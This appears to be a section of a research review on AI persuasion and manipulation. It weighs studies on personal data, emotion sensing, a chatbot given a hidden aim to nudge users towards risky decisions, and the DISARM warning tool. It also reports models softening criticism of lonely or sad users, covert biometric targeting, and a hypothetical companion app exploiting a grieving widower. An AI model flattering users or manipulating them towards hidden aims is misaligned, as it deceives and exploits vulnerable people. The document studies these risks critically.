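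The 2025 study by Moore and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against a basic inability. o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed about 0.5. The researchers tried several changes to the hidden game, with 20 games for each. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences did not raise o1-preview's win rate, but an example of a well-played game raised it from 20% to 60%. When the researchers made o1-preview choose on every turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80% of the time, about as often as when it could see the answers.

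If o1-preview had no idea how values lead to choices, offering it a choice of two moves would not have improved its performance that much. It seems more likely that it could use the answers but wasn't in the habit of asking. Moore and colleagues would reply that knowing to ask without a prompt is part of understanding other people. That is a fair point about theory of mind, but a model's habit of not asking offers little protection against manipulation, because an operator can remove it by changing the format.

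The change did not help every model. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the forced choice. The models that reason less asked more questions in every version, but did not win more often. In some cases they asked about everything in every game.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of MindGames with a model newer than o3. The closest experiments use different tasks and deal with beliefs rather than desires.

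*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on repeated hide-and-seek against simple programs whose exact beliefs the researchers could read. Giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's beliefs raised the share of its 54 decisions that matched the best available move from 66.7% to 96.3%. When it had to estimate those beliefs from earlier rounds, its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%. Like the much older o3, GPT-5.4 was better at using information about another mind than at obtaining it. But GPT-5.4 could not ask questions, and the rules fixed the opponent's goal.

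In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could give fictional characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Ava believe that a clock is still in the cupboard, a model could send her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. This suggests that at least some language models can plan around what others believe. However, the characters had no wants of their own and went wherever the model sent them. Slater and colleagues say their results don't show how models would do with desires or emotions.

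### When the system already has the answers

MindGames hides a target's values to test whether a model will ask about them, but a company that deploys a chatbot has no reason to hide such information from it. The widower's companion app has months of messages about his evenings and his late wife, so it never has to ask what he misses. If the operator gives the model those messages, its position is closer to o3's in the revealed games than in the hidden ones. A safety test that made o3 find out everything for itself would have recorded only its 6% score, and missed the 65% it scored when the values were revealed.

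When a model has no notes on a user, a designer can have it ask questions. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that users rarely state their preferences at the outset. Their system learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, asks a new user a few well-chosen questions and predicts the rest. Its answers matched users' actual preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning. They built it to make answers more useful, but the same questions would also help someone trying to persuade the user.

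A typical customer profile is still less useful than the one o3 had. When its target was the bot, o3 had exact, current information about what the target liked and disliked about the things under discussion. A customer profile that gives an age, a job and a personality score leaves the model to guess what the person wants from this choice.

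## Does personal information make a model more persuasive?

Personal information has usually made language models only slightly more persuasive, and in some experiments it has made no difference or made them less persuasive. The best-known exception is a debate study in which GPT-4 was much more persuasive when it had six facts about its opponent, such as age and employment status. But hardly any experiments have given a model information about what a particular person wants or fears and measured how much it helped.

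### A debate against GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 short online debates involving 900 people in the United States. Each person first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A program then paired them with another participant or with GPT-4 and assigned them one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's answers.

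The researchers sorted the topics into three groups of ten by how strongly people tended to feel about them. Two kinds of opponent, two levels of information and three groups of topics made 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

Before learning which side they would argue, participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, after which they rated their agreement again. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. When it had the survey answers, it was instructed to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

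Salvi and colleagues compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant.

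### What an 81% increase in the odds means

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 30 in 100 people who debate a human finish with a rating of 4 or 5 for their opponent's side. The odds of a high rating are then 30/70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.43 × 1.812 ≈ 0.78, which is a chance of 0.78/1.78, or about 44 in 100. In this example, an 81.2% increase in the odds would mean about 14 more people in 100 giving a high rating.

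Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644. Suppose two people start with the same opinion, and one debates GPT-4 with personal information while the other debates a human. If their final ratings differ, there is a 64.4% chance that the person who debated GPT-4 is closer to the side their opponent argued for. The chance would be 50% if GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive.

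The 64.4% figure compares people's final positions, so it doesn't measure how many people GPT-4 converted. Someone who finishes at 3 counts in GPT-4's favour if the other person finishes at 2, even if neither changed sides or moved towards their opponent. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because arguing for a position strengthens belief in it. Part of GPT-4's advantage was therefore that its opponents did not move away from its side. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 shifted people by 0.36 points more than a human did, which is 9% of the range of the five-point scale.

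### Did the personal information make the difference?

Measuring the effect of the personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the information raised the odds by about 49%. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about one time in 25 if the information had no effect. That implies a 95% interval from almost no increase in the odds to slightly more than a doubling. With 150 people in each of these conditions, the study is decent evidence that the information helped but poor evidence of how much.

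On the topics people felt most strongly about, GPT-4's advantage over a human was not significant, at +64.2% with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. That estimate is not much lower than the overall one and rests on a third of the data, so it doesn't show that personalization fails on strong opinions. In Salvi and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which left out the humans with personal information, the effect was significant in all three groups of topics.

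It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal information. Its arguments were mainly logical and factual, while people told more stories and made more appeals to similarity and trust. The measured features of its language were very similar with and without the information. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the information changed which issues GPT-4 raised and not how it wrote, but they call the mechanism "still a very open question".

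If they are right, GPT-4 may have stressed the cost of uniforms to someone out of work and discipline to a conservative. That would mean inferring what people care about from the groups they belong to, a crude kind of affective modeling. But GPT-4 could equally have been inferring what people already believed, and the study can't distinguish the two.

People who had the same information did no better than people without it. They may have had too little time to read their opponent's details and work out how to use them while writing an argument. Many people also had to defend a view they didn't hold, but GPT-4's advantage was still significant when the researchers kept only the human opponents who believed what they were arguing. Participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who thought they were debating an AI agreed with it more. Adjusting for this reduced the 81.2%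 only to 70.2%.

### Personal information compared with more facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, found that personal information makes models only very slightly more persuasive. Its three experiments included 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position out of 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between people the model had tried to persuade and a control group.

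The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversation. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second was to train the model on conversations accompanied by these answers and nine further facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. The third was to give all of this information to a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of several possible replies would shift the person's rating most. On average, personalization increased the shift by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method increased it by more than one point in any experiment.

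Other changes helped much more:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

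Hackenburg and colleagues think that facts explain much of this. Simply telling a model to be persuasive shifted people by 8.34 points, while telling it to provide information shifted them by 10.60. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies they tested, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, personal information had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims.

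The rate is only a rough guide because the strategies differed in other ways, and the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a wide interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The evidence that the information instruction helped is stronger because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

Two of the weaker strategies are closer to affective modeling. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing involves asking about the listener's experiences and exchanging stories. Both did worse than the plain instruction. This is some evidence against the idea that models persuade best by appealing to what people care about, although instructing a model to appeal to someone's values doesn't tell it what those values are.

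Persuading people with many factual claims is not always rational persuasion. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model that makes 25 claims, some of them false, can resemble Barnhill's member of Congress who overwhelms the audience with detail. It could manipulate people mainly through their beliefs, with little information about what any of them wants.

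Experiments with single written messages have also found little benefit. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages written by a model shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but there was no evidence that tailoring them to the reader worked better than sending everyone the same message. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 readers' personal attributes and told it to hide the targeting from them. The demographic details did not make its messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they caution that this may be a lower bound, because they tested one model and one way of instructing it.

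### Messages fitted to personality

Some of the more favourable evidence for personalization concerns personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used early OpenAI models to write messages for particular psychological types, across four studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first experiment, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet".

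People tended to prefer the advertisement written for their own personality type. Someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average preferred the version for extraverts by about 0.40 standard deviations more than an average person did. The effect was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, and was not significant for agreeableness. When Matz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 471 people, the effects were smaller, at 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness. They did not change significantly when participants were told that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities.

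These two experiments did not include a generic advertisement, so they can't show whether personalized advertisements work better than generic ones. They also measured which advertisement people thought was more effective, not whether anyone bought a phone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched how open they were to new experiences. That result also relies on people's judgments of the messages.

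Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, compared advertisements written by a model with ones written by human experts. The first study, with 400 people, used advertisements written for readers high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Readers with the matching trait chose the model's version 51.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. In the second study, 800 people saw untargeted advertisements based on general principles such as authority and scarcity, and they chose the model's version 59.1% of the time.

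These results don't show that general tactics work better for models than personalization does, because neither study compared a personalized advertisement with a generic one. The second study also used images, which the first did not, and the model may have done better in it partly because its images and text went together well.

### What happens when the profile is wrong?

A model can become less persuasive by personalizing a message for the wrong person. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six social media posts asking for donations to six cancer research charities. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the others.

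Some posts were generic, and others were written for one of 24 types of reader, defined by age group, gender, politics and religiosity. In a third version, the researchers deliberately mismatched the post and the reader, so an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, correct personalization did not significantly raise donations compared with generic posts, and false personalization lowered them. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and falsely personalized posts 11.0%. The gain from correct personalization was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post.

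These averages combine posts by GPT-4.5 and by people. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same in both experiments, but the human posts in the second came from new writers, who wrote the personalized ones for people like themselves. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from the human posts, although the analysis found no significant difference between human and GPT-4.5 posts in how much personalization helped. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's personalized posts 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts 4.94, and its falsely personalized posts 4.55.

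This is close to the test of giving a model another user's profile. GPT-4.5 was clearly using the profiles, because its ratings fell when it was given the wrong ones. But even with the correct profiles, its posts were no more convincing than generic posts.

The result also makes the advertising experiments by Matz and colleagues harder to interpret. When people choose between an advertisement for their own type and one for the opposite type, their preference combines the appeal gained from a good match with the appeal lost from a bad one. Caffier and colleagues' ratings suggest that for GPT-4.5, most of the difference in appeal could come from the bad match.

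### Personalized advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice often have no settled opinion. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, studied this situation with 407 people in the UK, using a scenario about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Participants read that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts using the same prepared arguments in every conversation.

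For half of the participants, the assistant explained these arguments with analogies from their job, field of study or hobbies. When the assistant had a neutral tone, the analogies made it less persuasive, by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Praise and emojis without the analogies also made it less persuasive, but an assistant that combined them with the analogies was about as persuasive as a neutral one without analogies. Neither the analogies nor the tone had a detectable effect on decisions. In every condition, 54% to 60% of the people who had approved the budget later rejected it.

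The analogies added about 21 words to an answer but no information about the budget, and they may have diluted the arguments. Their negative effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length and readability. The assistant also told people it was using their background, which may have made its purpose more obvious. Most importantly, it could not choose different arguments for different people, which is what Salvi and colleagues suspect GPT-4 did.

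*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study that gave a model far more personal information. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a long survey covering life events, hobbies, personal circumstances and psychological traits, and the control group's had no personal information.

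Personalization made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot. After the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations for the memory group and 0.41 for the survey group. The memory group's chatbot had no personal information to use that day, but it did have instructions on how to personalize its replies, so the instructions alone may have made people less receptive. The survey group's gap narrowed over the following days.

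On the last day, participants considered unusual uses for a household object, including some impossible ones suggested by the AI. Personalization did not make them accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance. The rate at which people revealed personal information also grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory. If that holds up, memory could help a manipulator collect information even when it doesn't make the advice more convincing.

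This study provides little evidence about deliberate manipulation, because the chatbot was not trying to change anyone's mind. In a pilot, the chatbot sometimes intensified the emotional content of conversations, and the researchers then told it to avoid doing so. A company that wanted to keep the widower paying for its companion app might instead have the chatbot intensify that content.

### Why do the results conflict?

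The studies made different comparisons, so their effects can't be ranked by size. In the table, d is a difference measured in standard deviations.

| Study | What the persuader knew | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without them | Odds about 49% higher, p = 0.04 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitude and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Models without them | +0.43 points out of 100 |
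| Matz and colleagues, first two experiments | One personality trait | Advertisement for the opposite trait | Stronger preference for three traits of four |
| Meguellati and colleagues | One personality trait | Human advertisement for the same trait | 51.1% against 48.9%, not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic post | No significant gain |
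| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic post | 13.7% of bonus against 11.1% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work or study, hobbies | Same arguments without analogies | About −7 points out of 100 in a neutral tone |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Long survey | Chatbot without it | Willingness to take advice after day one, d = −0.41 |

Chance probably explains part of the disagreement. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects, because a modest effect is significant in a small sample only when chance inflates the estimate. The debate study's result for personal information was barely significant, with 150 people on each side. Hackenburg and colleagues had far more data, and their interval rules out a large average effect from the methods they used.

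A missing control group can also make personalization look more effective than it is. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots adapted their political arguments to participants' stated preferences. In a later analysis, personalization came out as the most effective strategy. Lin's team then ran a fourth experiment that included people who received no personalization, and found no significant difference between them and those who did.

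Combining published studies doesn't resolve the question yet. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and people were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Only one of those studies, the debate study, used personalization.

Some of the conflict comes from what researchers measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes how persuasive people find a message from how far their attitudes move. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. The personality studies relied on people's opinions of advertisements, so they may be better evidence that people like personalized messages than that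 people act on them.

Personal information may also help more when a model can say less. In the debates, GPT-4 had only one or two sentences per stage, so it had to choose its points carefully. A model that makes 25 claims is likely to include one that suits the listener even without personal information. This would explain why personal information helped more in the debates than in Hackenburg's conversations, but nobody seems to have varied both the length of the argument and the information available.

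Conversation could also make a profile redundant, since people reveal a lot about themselves when they reply. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each person's reasons for their opinion in advance, but those reasons are likely to come up in the first few messages anyway, so a model without a profile would soon have the same information. If this were the main explanation, profiles should help much more with single messages, where the reader can't reply. The political experiments with single messages found no such benefit.

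A more promising possibility is that the models used the personal information poorly. In MindGames, only reasoning models did much better when given a target's values. Most of the models in the profile experiments were not reasoning models, and Yazan and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning. A reasoning model might use the same profile more effectively, if the profile contained useful information.

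### Demographics, attitudes, personality and desires

According to Yazan and colleagues, the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's demographics shouldn't help if those demographics don't matter much to that person. They recommend using richer psychological information, such as personality or moral values.

The example of the widower shows how much the kind of information could matter. The app might have his demographics (a retired man of 74 who left school at 16), his stated attitude (paid companionship is a waste of money) and a personality test result (introverted). It would not learn from any of this that he wants someone to talk to in the evenings and is afraid of losing a year of conversations.

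Researchers have most often tested personalizing messages by demographics, and found small or inconsistent gains in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested stated attitudes thoroughly and found a small gain. Most of the evidence on personality is about which messages people prefer. Outside MindGames, researchers have done very little direct testing of wants and fears.

The closest attempt among the advertising studies is probably one by Matz and colleagues, who had ChatGPT write messages about exercise for people who differed in regulatory focus, the tendency to pursue good outcomes or to avoid bad ones. Regulatory focus has more to do with motivation than age or gender does, but it doesn't identify what a person is pursuing or avoiding. If two people are equally focused on avoiding bad outcomes, one might fear a heart attack and the other might fear being laughed at in a gym, so a good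 message for one could be useless for the other.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, asked people to describe a value that was important to them and explain why. GPT-4 used their answers and demographic details to write persuasive texts on ten topics from the debate study. These texts shifted people no more than neutral ones did (d = −0.01). The experiment had no GPT-4 texts without personal information, so it can't show whether using people's values made the texts more or less persuasive. Other studies have found that generic messages from models do change attitudes, so something other than the use of values may have made these texts ineffective. The study was also not preregistered.

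Other studies collected information about wants and fears without isolating its effect. When people explained their views on social care to Hackenburg and colleagues' models, some might have mentioned a fear of ending up in a care home, but the researchers did not compare explanations that included fears with those that included only beliefs. The long survey in *Tailored to you* covered life events that probably included losses and worries, but that chatbot was not meant to persuade.

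The small average gain in political conversations is still a reason for caution about how much knowing someone's desires and fears would add there. A person's own reasons for an opinion ought to be among the most useful things a persuader can know, yet knowing them helped by less than one point in 100. Cancelling a subscription is a different kind of decision, because the widower can stay without changing his mind about anything. None of these experiments measured whether personal information makes people like him more likely to keep paying.

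## Does reading a person's emotional state change how a model influences them?

Information about a person's feelings can change what a language model tells them, even when nobody has asked the model to persuade them. There is much less evidence that this information makes the model more persuasive. The most direct test is a small experiment in which a chatbot secretly received people's heart-rate and pupil data. The chatbot changed people's opinions more often when it had the data, but its instructions were also different in that condition, which may explain the result.

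### Lasting traits and passing feelings

The profiles in most persuasion experiments describe traits that stay the same during a conversation, such as age or personality, but feelings can change from one message to the next. The companion app's notes may record that the widower is lonely, but not that his mood lifted tonight when the chatbot mentioned his garden and sank when it mentioned the fee.

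Knowing a person's current mood would help a manipulator with timing. An app could save its offer of a more expensive plan for an evening when the user is especially low, much as advertisers could have used the moods that Facebook could reportedly detect in teenagers. Mood readings would also help a chatbot tell whether an appeal is working. If one gets no emotional response, the chatbot can try another, without knowing why either appeal works. The user's replies already provide some of this feedback, but people choose what they write and have much less control over their heart rate.

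### A chatbot with heart-rate data

In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. They first rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 20 statements on subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living, and picked four on which they had a clear view. In each conversation, the chatbot argued against one of these views for six to eight minutes, in replies of at most two sentences.

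In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received sensor data with every turn, showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it had neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout and learned only halfway through the session that the chatbot could use the signals.

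| | With sensing | Without sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness before participants knew (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot's side | 25 of 47 conversations | 12 of 46 |
| Opinion did not move | 16 of 47 | 28 of 46 |
| Opinion moved away | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Chatbot replies containing a question mark | 67.9% | 91.9% |

The sensing raised the chatbot's rating by 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17) before participants knew about it. Even with the sensing, the average rating was slightly below the midpoint of the scale. The figures for opinions cover all four conversations, including those after participants learned about the sensing, so they don't measure the effect of hidden sensing alone. They leave out three conversations in which the participant started at the neutral midpoint and the chatbot had no opposing side to take.

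With sensing, opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position. That is almost a tenth of the scale's range, whereas personal information added less than a hundredth in Hackenburg's political conversations. But the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, so the true effect could be tiny. With only 24 participants, all recruited through university channels, the estimate may also be too high.

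### Did the chatbot read people's feelings?

The experiment can't show whether the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly, because nobody compared its guesses with what participants felt. A change in heart rate could reflect anger, excitement or the effort of thinking up a reply within the 50-second time limit. The researchers also treat the signals as ambiguous.

The extra instructions are a bigger problem, because a model that has to name someone's state and choose a tone before replying may write better arguments even if the data are useless. A preliminary test varied the data and the instructions separately, though it measured only whether replies seemed to respond to emotion. Four judges saw a response to emotion in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both, 38 when it had only the instructions, 7 when it had only the data, and 18 when it had neither.

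So the model's replies showed little change unless it had both the data and instructions to use it. This doesn't show that the data had to be accurate, because another person's heart rate or invented numbers might have produced equally emotional replies. As with profiles, a better experiment would keep the instructions the same in every conversation and sometimes swap in another participant's signals.

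With sensing, the chatbot also asked fewer questions, and conversations were 0.77 turns shorter (the overall average was about six and a half). In one reply without sensing, it asked, "Is the value of art limited to human creation?", while in one with sensing it asserted that AI tools weaken students' critical thinking. People may simply have found the assertive style more convincing. However, some replies with sensing also included rhetorical questions, and the researchers did not test whether style explained the ratings.

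The chatbot without sensing could still infer emotions from what people said, so the comparison is between a model with only words and a model that also had sensor data and instructions to use it. Each conversation also covered a different topic, and GPT-4 Turbo is an old model. A newer model might use the sensor data better, or might infer so much from the words that the sensor data adds nothing.

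### Models criticise lonely people less

A much simpler cue, one sentence about how the user has been feeling, can make models less likely to criticise. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, studied this as a form of sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear even when the evidence contradicts it.

One study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first judged each post as an account of somebody else's behaviour, then received the same post as a message from the user. In one example, a juror recognises the defendant as a man he disliked at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury to convict. A model judged this highly unethical when it was presented as somebody else's behaviour. When the juror was the user, the model's response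 was only that it might have been beneficial to disclose the connection. When the model also had a note that the user had been feeling sad, its response was that his satisfaction was understandable.

Even without any information about users' feelings, models withheld many of their criticisms from users, ranging from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. The wording may explain part of this, since the models were asked to evaluate the stranger's actions but received the user's post with no request. The next comparison avoids this problem because the user's message stayed the same and only the note about their feelings changed.

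On average across the models, a note that the user was lonely raised the share of withheld criticisms by 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8, the smallest increase of the seven feelings tested (the others were sadness, anger, contentment and optimism). Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the feeling. It had judged 164 of the 200 people to be in the wrong, so an increase of 25 points means that it withheld criticism from another 41 of them. GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 changed moderately, and Llama and Claude changed least.

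When the user was happy, the effect was still more than half the average effect of loneliness, which suggests that models weren't responding only to vulnerability. Li and colleagues did not include a note with no emotional content, such as one saying that the user had been busy, so some of the effect may come from any personal remark. The effect of loneliness was five points larger than that of joy, which is better evidence that the particular feeling matters.

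Li and colleagues also tested 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. Negative feelings mostly made models avoid taking a position by restating the opinion, asking a question that changed the subject, or comforting the user without addressing the claim. GPT-4o, acting as an outside judge, had disagreed with only about 38 of the posts. On those, a note about anger raised the rate at which it dodged the issue by 63.2 percentage points, or about 24 replies. Claude barely changed on these posts.

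Claude was much more affected when users mentioned their distress in an earlier message than when the information was in the system prompt, the operator's background instructions to the model. In the conflicts, a user's own mention of distress raised Claude's rate of withheld criticism by 16 points. Testing with only the system prompt would have made Claude look more resistant than it was.

### Influence without an aim

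No one instructed these models to persuade users, flatter them or keep them talking. The models may have learned from human writing that people are gentler with someone who is upset, or from training that users reward a sympathetic reply. Either would be enough for emotional information to change a model's behaviour. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar effect on factual accuracy. When users expressed sadness, models gave less accurate answers and agreed more often with their mistaken beliefs, especially if the models had been trained to be warm.

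Suppose the widower writes that he has stopped answering his daughter's calls because she cancelled a visit. A model with no notes on him might reply that this is unfair to her, while one whose notes describe him as lonely might reply only that he must have felt let down. If he then goes on ignoring her, he will have fewer people to talk to and more reason to keep paying for the app, even though nobody designed the reply to have that effect.

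Whether this is manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent, as with the algorithm that keeps whichever notification works. Li and colleagues describe the ethical concern as a system strategically adjusting its replies to sustain engagement. Their experiment shows that the system adjusts its replies, but not that it does so strategically. A gentler reply can sometimes be the right one, since a person in acute distress may need comfort before criticism.

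The experiment also had no human participants, so it can't show how the replies would affect anyone. It does show a kind of influence that persuasion experiments would miss, because they measure how far a model moves people from their starting opinion, and these models became more likely to leave that opinion unchanged.

### Telling people about the sensing

In *Sensed but Not Told*, the experimenter told participants before the third conversation that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. After this disclosure, ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness dropped by about 1.6 points, but opinions showed no comparable change. The advantage from sensing in those ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not statistically significant.

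People may therefore have thought less of the chatbot's arguments without becoming harder to persuade. But the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so something else about the second half of the session could have lowered the ratings. Gradual boredom probably doesn't explain the drop, because ratings had risen slightly between the first and second conversations. A proper test of disclosure would require telling some people at the start and never telling others.

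A general notice also gives people little to act on. One participant who knew about the signals "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The researchers propose an indicator that always shows when the chatbot is using sensor data, a log that outsiders can check, and an off switch. They want the switch to remove the instructions as well as the data, which makes sense because the instructions might have caused some of the effect.

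### Pointing out the tactics

A more specific warning can work much better, at least when the software has information about what the manipulator is doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.

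About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and labelled the pressure in its replies as emotional, cognitive or social. When a participant clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be affecting the reader and what aim it might serve. A summary tracked the tactics over the whole conversation.

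People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points, so this evidence is far stronger than the sensing experiment's evidence about disclosure. People also trusted the chatbot's intentions less with the interface, though their plans to follow its advice changed less than their opinion of its ethics.

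Only 4.6% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, while 40.5% showed no resistance at all. People can apparently discount advice while staying polite to whoever gives it.

DISARM is hard to use elsewhere mainly because it depended on the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded its hidden aim and the tactic it would use, and the interface displayed both. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers' own labels scored only 0.35 to 0.49 against each other, so part of the difficulty may be that people don't agree on what counts as manipulation.

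The companion app's operator could supply the chatbot's plan, but an operator who wants to stop the widower cancelling has little reason to, so an independent warning tool would have to work from the text. It would also have to avoid flagging honest chatbots, and Smith and colleagues did not test the warnings on one. People might have discounted good advice just as heavily if the interface had labelled it manipulative. The warnings also made the researchers' view of the chatbot fairly plain, which may have influenced the ratings participants gave a few minutes later.

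### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation, harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to a summary by EPR, a European network of disability services. Loneliness and grief are not on the list. The widower might qualify because he is 74 or short of money, but a well-paid man of 40 with the same grief probably would not. The separate ban on manipulation has no such list, so it could protect both men. However, both bans require significant harm, and a monthly subscription fee may not count as significant.

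The Act has different rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as those that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya defines biometric data as data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Heart rate and pupil size appear to fit that definition, but what someone writes does not, so a chatbot that infers loneliness from typed messages is not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

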